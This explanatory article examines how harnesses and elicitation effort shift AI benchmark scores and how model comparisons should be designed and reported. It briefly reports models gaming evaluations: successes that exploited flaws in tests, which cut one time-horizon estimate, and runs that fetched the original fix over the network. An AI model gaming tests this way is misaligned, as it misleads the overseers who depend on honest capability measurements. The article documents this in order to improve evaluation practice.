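Even within one harness, testing can miss rare successes. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Attackers can often tell whether a break-in worked, so they can realistically keep trying unless their failures alert the defenders.

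Testers can look for signs that more effort has stopped helping, such as scores that level off as the token budget grows or similar results from several very different harnesses. A score far below the worrying level is also more reassuring than one just below it. None of this is proof, and taking the best score from many harnesses can overstate the model's ability, because that score may be due to luck or to a grader that accepted wrong answers.

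### One model at 33% and 62.2%

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) gives an early example of how much elicitation can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple harness, while the best public leaderboard entry known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The model would have exceeded a safety limit of 50% in the second test but not in the first.

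They named the two approaches *low elicitation* and *high elicitation*. The low-elicitation harness was the same for every model, with no task-specific prompts or method for choosing the best of several attempts. The high-elicitation scores came from the best harnesses on public leaderboards, which often used more computation and separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

The 29-point gap therefore combines ability that the simple harness failed to bring out, the effect of extra computation, and the benefit of knowing what SWE-bench tasks look like. On a leaderboard, that last part is benchmark overfitting. A safety tester may still want to include it, because an attacker with one goal can also fit a harness to that goal, and can automate much of the work with software. But the attacker needs some way to tell which changes help, and may not have anything like the hundreds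 of public SWE-bench tasks that harness developers could practise on.

The high-elicitation figure wasn't the maximum either, since the model's best entry in Liu and colleagues' copy of the leaderboard solved 63.4%.

### A gap between models, not harnesses

*Frontier Lag*, a much-cited audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), uses the word "elicitation" in a different sense. They collected 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and obtained the full text of 4,766. They measured how far the models in these papers lagged behind the best ones available, and called this lag the *publication elicitation gap*.

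The audit measures the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each paper, it subtracts the score of the strongest model the paper tested from the score of the strongest model on the market at the time of the test. The first version of the audit reported a median gap of 10.85 points, and a September 2026 revision reports 10.45 points for 12,668 papers. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

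None of those points measures the effect of a harness. The gap would be zero for a paper that tested the best available model without tools, and large for one that tested an older model in an excellent harness.

The size of the gap also depends on an assumption about dates. Most papers don't state when the tests were run, so the audit assumes 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that state a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose newer models, so this doesn't prove that the larger figure is wrong. But if many papers took longer than 180 days to appear, the audit has compared their models with some that didn't exist when the tests were run.

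The audit's findings about missing details are more relevant to elicitation. Of 524 full texts about models capable of extended reasoning, only 111 state whether extended reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. An official who reads that "AI" failed at some dangerous task often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to make it succeed.

Correcting for each missing setting separately and multiplying the losses would overcorrect, because the settings can partly make up for one another. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 63% remains. But they acknowledge that the effects are unlikely to be independent. For example, longer reasoning can make up for a missing component of the harness.

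### Do harnesses change how safely a model behaves?

A harness might also affect whether a model gives biased or misleading answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and unnecessary refusals. The current version of the paper analyses 60,112 scored answers, down from 62,808 in the first version.

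The models answered each question directly and in three harnesses. On average, 75.9% of answers were safe without a harness. The share was almost the same in a loop of reasoning and acting (75.1%) and when other agents reviewed the answer (75.0%). It fell to 68.6% in the third harness, *map-reduce*, where one call split the question into parts, separate workers handled them, and a final call combined their results.

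Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the workers in the map-reduce harness usually didn't see the choices. Gringras restored the choices for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with choices restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
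| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the choices recovered about 91% of what Opus had lost but none of what Llama had lost. At least for Opus, the harness had mostly changed the question rather than the model's tendency to give safe answers.

In a second experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers were safer by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. Part of the difference may come from grading, since a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. When the format stayed the same, the harness made almost no difference. Out of 1,100 answers in each condition, the models gave 772 good multiple-choice answers both with and without the harness, and 837 good open-ended answers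 with it and 843 without it.

However, this second experiment used a milder version of map-reduce in which every worker received the whole question. Making several calls and combining the answers did little harm, but the experiment didn't test the effect of splitting up a question.

A developer who checked only the small averages would also miss larger, sometimes opposite, effects. On sycophancy, map-reduce made Opus's score 16.8 points worse and Llama's 18.8 points better. Adding reviewers cut models' accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose answer was stated in the text.

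None of these questions requires a long series of actions, so a good harness can do little to help. A model can't even begin a hacking test without tools. Gringras says it is unclear whether tests of scheming, deception or knowledge about weapons would be equally sensitive to format. The small harness effects in this study are therefore weak evidence that the harness would matter little in tests of dangerous agents.

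### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR tests how well models can work on their own, and many forecasts of AI progress rely on its results. It summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR chooses a harness for each model. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they pick a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, so that a harness that did well on the development set by luck doesn't inflate the results. They also check the runs for cheating and for token limits that were too tight.

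METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct takes one action at a time and shows the model the result. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before each action, several copies of the model propose actions, others rate them, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated one.

Critics have asked whether commercial coding harnesses would give longer horizons. In February, METR (2026) published a comparison using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It estimated uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, or recalculating the result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

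METR gave the commercial harnesses some advantages in the comparison. It inspected tasks on which they did much worse than its own harnesses, and corrected the scores where a technical fault was responsible. It also raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

Other conditions may have held Claude Code and Codex back. Both are mostly for people who check on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also thinks that extra prompting against giving up early might have helped moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex, a model built for that harness, might have done better than GPT-5. The results are good evidence that METR hadn't missed a large, easy gain for these two models, but they can't show how much a determined team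 could gain by building a new harness for one dangerous task.

### How a new harness can bend a trend line

A modest gain in pass rate can become a large gain in time horizon. If t is the time a task takes a human and T is the model's time horizon, a curve like METR's can be written as

log[p / (1 − p)] = β × log₂(T / t)

where p is the chance of success and β is how quickly the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. A harness that adds δ to the log-odds of every task multiplies the time horizon by 2^(δ/β). Suppose that β is 0.6, so that success falls from 50% to about 35% when a task becomes twice as long. A harness that raises success from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds and makes the horizon 1.6 times as long.

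Suppose that time horizons really double every four months, or grow eightfold in a year. If testers use the old harness at the start of the year and the better one at the end, the measured growth is 8 × 1.6, or 12.8-fold. The doubling time then appears to be 3.3 months, and a reader might conclude that models had started to improve faster. Over four years, the same change of harness would reduce the apparent doubling time only to 3.8 months. A single change matters less as the record gets longer, but harnesses that keep improving would keep the measured growth rate too high.

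Using the same harness for every model avoids this problem, but old models may be unable to use it and new ones may do better without it. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and to Inspect, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out some of the oldest, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because they would have needed major changes to the tool-calling harness. The new estimates generally fell within the old uncertainty intervals, so the move doesn't seem to have distorted the trend much.

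Elicitation effort can also differ between the models in a trend, even when they nominally share a harness. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others. METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. A trend line through lower bounds gives the right growth rate only if every model falls short of its best by roughly the same factor.

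Pimpale and colleagues faced a trade-off between these problems. Their low-elicitation forecast used comparable data points but made conservative predictions. Their high-elicitation forecast added leaderboard scores to those results, which brought it closer to the best public systems. But the harness almost always differed between leaderboard entries, so the slope of this forecast reflects progress in both models and harnesses. This makes it more useful for predicting what people will be able to do with AI than for predicting how much the next model will add.

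### What is getting harder to measure

Time horizons have also passed 16 hours, the most that METR's earlier tasks could reliably measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported results on harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original plot, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months among the newest models. The change from four months to 3.6 is small enough that new tasks or better elicitation could explain it, even if progress had not sped up.

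METR also tested models on work that software can't easily grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

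Elicitation is also harder on these tasks. Engineers improving a coding harness can run tests after every change, but here they would need people to judge the results each time. With few judgements and some disagreement between judges, they could easily keep a useless change or discard a good one. A low score on designing evaluations could therefore reflect either the model's poor judgement or a harness that engineers had no quick way to improve.

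### Official requirements and current practice

Developers of the most advanced models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Their elicitation should match both what realistic misusers could achieve and the tools and harnesses the developer expects in normal use. A developer therefore can't justify a low score just by pointing out that most customers use a simple chat window. It is hard to decide what a realistic misuser could achieve, since that depends on skill, budget and how long the model stays available.

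The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks at how results change across model versions and levels of elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor say it treats a single benchmark score as only a snapshot. The institute also develops Inspect, the software METR uses to run its tests. Inspect makes it easier to repeat an evaluation with a different harness.

A developer's own staff can provide evidence that a short outside test would miss. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, includes a summary by METR (2026). METR had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and also used answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on the questionnaire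 answers and one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. Weak elicitation can undermine this type of negative conclusion. People who use a model every day may have found better ways of working with it than an evaluator can in a few weeks, so asking them reduces the risk. But the evaluator then depends on information from the company whose model it is assessing. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final version.

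### Does strong elicitation exaggerate the risk?

Most people won't build a specialised harness or pay for hundreds of attempts. If a model can do something dangerous only after weeks of expert work, its maximum score overstates what an ordinary user could do with it. Restricting the model on that basis could also deny it to people with legitimate uses.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate practical ability because their tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's results with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison doesn't show that METR put too much effort into eliciting the models' abilities. Still, a tester who combines a heavily tuned harness with unusually tidy tasks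 could overestimate what an attacker would achieve.

Whether to use the maximum score depends on the harm. For biased advice to customers, the number of people affected matters most, so a developer should test the harness those customers use. For an attack that could do great damage if it succeeded once, a small group of skilled people may account for most of the risk, so their harness matters more than the average user's. The maximum also becomes more relevant over time, because someone can publish a good harness and others can then use it without repeating the weeks of work it took to build. If the developer has let anyone download the model, it can't withdraw the model when that happens.

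A safety test can report a model's scores in both a simple harness and an expert-tuned one, as Pimpale and colleagues did, and state what each score required, including the cost, the number of attempts and any help from the benchmark's own tests. A decision-maker learns more from seeing both 33% in a simple harness and 62.2% after expert tuning than from either number alone. The gap gives some idea of how much protection comes from attackers being unskilled, which may change.

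## How should a comparison between models be designed and reported?

Safety testers look for the most a model can do, but people who compare models have other questions, and each question needs a different design. A researcher may want to know which model does best under identical conditions, while a customer may want to know which finished product does best. A company writing its own harness may want to know how much a published ranking is likely to change in that harness.

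### One locked harness for every model

In a *locked-harness* comparison, testers run every model in the same harness, with the same tasks, limits and grader. SWE-bench Bash Only does this with mini-swe-agent, and Epoch AI recommends a standardised harness for comparing models. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier results for the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their models in the same harness.

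When all models are tested in the same locked harness, none can score higher because its developer built better tools, but the scores may understate what all the models can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites a SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest of those scores, scored 55.4% in Claude Code.

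A shared harness can also favour one developer's models if the developer trained them with similar tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests Codex, OpenAI's own harness, for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so testers can inspect it and keep to one version, but OpenAI trained its models to use Codex's patch format.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives some idea of how large this bias can be. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode, with three attempts per task. Moving from Claude Code to its native harness raised Kimi's average score by 0.055 and GPT-5.5's by 0.019. Claude Code is Opus's native harness, so using it for all three models helped Opus slightly, though the models ranked in the same order in every harness.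 Kimi also scored 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so Claude Code may simply have suited it badly.

The programming interface used to reach a model can put it at a disadvantage. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts support. Sending every model identical requests may therefore make a comparison unfair.

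### Each model in its best harness

To compare products, testers run each model in its native harness or in the strongest one available. Terminal-Bench 3.0 mostly follows this design. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task out of 74. Epoch AI and OpenAI recommend strong harnesses for measuring what the best models can do, and OpenAI adds that testers should label the result as a comparison of systems.

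Zhang and colleagues accept the argument that people choosing a product should only compare models together with their harnesses, since nobody uses a model without one. But they point out that many readers treat the same scores as a ranking of the models themselves, and for that purpose the harness's contribution is an error.

Letting each company choose its harness also favors companies with larger engineering budgets. A company that can pay a team to tune its harness for months may beat one with an equally good model and no such team. On the Terminal-Bench list, GLM 5.2 scored 5.1% in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. GLM might have scored higher in a different harness, but the list has no second GLM score.

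Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark. Testers can reduce this risk by requiring every team to tune its harness on tasks outside the benchmark, as METR does with its own harnesses, and by giving each team the same budget.

### A grid of models and harnesses

A grid, in which every model runs in every harness, measures how far the ranking depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues recommend it when testers don't lock the harness. The smallest version has two models, A and B, and two harnesses, 1 and 2, with the same tasks, run environment, grading script and stopping rules throughout. From the four scores, testers can calculate

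(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

Subtracting the gap between the models in one harness from the gap in the other gives zero if the two gaps are the same. If the difference is large, a ranking from one harness is a poor guide to the ranking in the other.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues compared a larger grid of four general-purpose harnesses and up to four models, on up to six benchmarks. They counted only successes from attempts that finished normally, and divided each model's score in a harness by its best score in any of the four. A harness's rating is the geometric mean of these ratios across models. A harness that reaches 100% of one model's best score and 50% of another's gets about 71, compared with 75 for an ordinary average, so a bad result with one model lowers the rating more. OpenCode had the highest rating, but the order of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.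 The ratings are relative, so adding a better harness would lower the others.

When a study tests every model in every harness, the results depend on which harnesses it includes and how it adapts them. *Pairing Matters* (2026) used this design and simplified a harness that follows a fixed sequence of stages, having it produce a single candidate patch and leaving out its internal tests. This made the conditions more equal, but the tested harness differed somewhat from the one its designers had released.

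Grids are also expensive. Testing five models in five harnesses requires 25 configurations, compared with five if the harness is locked. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, and their leaderboard still doesn't have every model in every harness.

### Two winners from one set of scores

Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, attempt so many tasks that luck doesn't affect the results. Each model's developer has built a native harness for it, and the testers also use a neutral one.

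| Model | Neutral harness | Alder's native harness | Birch's native harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Birch | 63% | 61% | 64% |

Birch leads Alder by 63% to 60% on a leaderboard that runs every model in the same neutral harness, but Alder leads by 66% to 64% on a leaderboard that compares native products. Neither leaderboard is mistaken, and Alder is the better choice for a customer who will use one of the two products.

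The other two scores for each model help a company that is writing its own harness. Outside their native harnesses, Alder scores 60% and 54%, while Birch scores 63% and 61%, so Birch is the safer choice. The grid also suggests that Alder wins among the products because its harness suits it in particular. That harness isn't better for every model, since Birch does worse in it than in the neutral one.

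Real models have similarly switched rank between harnesses. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 when each ran in its native harness but lost to it in OpenHands, although both gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

### The Harness Card

A reader can't tell which design produced a score unless the testers describe the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a *Harness Card*, which describes the harness in seven layers. The table shows a shortened card with the settings of the "full" harness from their experiment.

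| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Container, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Tools, their descriptions, the form of error messages | Only tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions |
| Context | Maximum context, summarising, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarised, keyword search of past steps |
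| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule, delegation | Three retries, can return to an earlier state |
| Observability | Logs and other records for later audits | Full logs, last ten states saved |
| Verification | Checks on the output, tests and final patch | Self-check at each step, full validation of output |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | List of allowed tools |

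Readers can compare two cards to see where the harnesses differ, and anyone trying to reproduce a score can see which settings to copy. But the required fields don't include the maximum reply length, which probably caused part of OpenCode's large deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. Zhang and colleagues capped replies at 4,096 tokens in their own experiment and reported this among the model settings instead. The card also has no fields for the harness's version, the number of runs or the cost, although submitters can add them.

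A more basic objection is that disclosure doesn't correct a confounded comparison. If Alder's and Birch's developers each publish a complete card with their native scores, readers will know that the harnesses differed, but they won't know how Birch would have done in Alder's harness unless someone runs it there. Zhang and colleagues therefore want disclosure in addition to a locked harness or a grid.

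They also concede that disclosure alone may not prevent *adversarial harness selection*. A developer could test its model and a rival's in ten harnesses, then publish the results from the one that most favoured its own model, with an accurate card. To prevent this, an independent tester can choose the harnesses before seeing any scores. OpenAI's playbook includes this option for controlled comparisons, as a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.

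### More harnesses or more tasks

Hardy and colleagues advise people who want to rank models to test the same models in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change. Under their reliability formula, even unlimited tasks can't raise the reliability of a model ranking above

V / (V + C/k)

where V is the variance between models, C is the variance from models suiting different harnesses, and k is the number of harnesses. If C is as large as V, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three.

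On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, adding tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could exceed 0.75 reliability by adding tasks alone. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings from two different harnesses would agree, from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where 1 is perfect agreement. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58.

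For a general ranking across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100. Using many benchmarks doesn't help someone who only wants to know which model is best at repairing software, since results on airline bookings and web browsing aren't relevant to that question.

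### How many tasks and runs are enough

Using more tasks helps testers detect a gap between two particular configurations, and so does giving both configurations the same tasks. If each gets its own set, one may score higher because its tasks were easier. On shared tasks, testers can set aside those that both solve or both fail and compare the rest. When each configuration solves about 80% of the tasks and their results differ on 14%, separate sets would each need more than twice as many tasks as the shared set to give the same precision.

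Liu and Han found that two harnesses running the same model got different results on about 14% of tasks, or six out of 45. If all six favour the same harness, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If only five tasks differed and all favoured the same harness, it would be about 6%, which isn't significant. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a 13-point gap only about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks detects a gap of about five points 80% of the time.

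Two models usually disagree on more tasks than two harnesses do. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, changing the model changed 26% of outcomes. If f is the share of tasks with different outcomes and n is the number of tasks, the gap that a test detects four times in five is roughly

2.8 × √(f/n)

With 445 tasks, the formula gives five points for f = 0.14 and almost seven for f = 0.26. These values are slightly too low, so comparing two models on a benchmark of this size can easily miss a real gap of five points.

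Reruns help because a single run can't show whether a task's outcome reflects the configuration or luck. If one model solves a task in both runs and the other fails it in both, that is better evidence of a real difference than one success and one failure from a single run. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a researcher with only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

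Reruns can't make up for a small or unusual set of tasks. A tester who can run 900 attempts per model will usually learn more from 450 tasks run twice than from 45 tasks run 20 times.

### What to look for beside a score

A published score should come with at least the harness and its version, the tools, the network access, the budgets, the version of the grader, the number of runs and the cost.

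The harness version matters because a harness can change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a model tested in March may outscore one tested in January only because of the upgrade. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so readers should also check which tasks were run.

The list of tools shows what help the model had, and the network rules show whether it could look up the answer. In the runs Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of attempts in which they fetched the original repair, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network.

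Budgets include time, steps, tokens, the length of each reply and the amount of reasoning. Liu and Han gave their three harnesses the same step limit and network access, and listed the settings that still differed, such as time limits. According to OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of simulated cyberattacks, and results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

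Readers need to know the grader's version to tell which scores can be compared. Scores from SWE-Bench Pro, for example, cannot be compared with scores from V2, which has repaired tests and stricter grading. Readers should also check whether anyone inspected the successes. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers excluded successes that had exploited flaws in the tests.

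If the testers ran each configuration once, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence, even on several hundred tasks. An average over several runs is more informative, especially if the testers also give the individual scores. Readers should check that the reported score isn't the best of several attempts.

Configurations that solve the same number of tasks can differ in cost. Arjmandi found almost no difference in average pass rate between native and neutral harnesses, but each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Vats and Golev recommend choosing a model and harness together, based on their pass rate within a limit on tokens and waiting time.

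If a user can recognise a success and keep retrying, the expected cost of a solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $5 per solved task, while one that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $10. But the first agent fails an average of four times for every success and the second about 0.67 times, so the first is cheaper overall only if checking a failed attempt costs less than $1.50.
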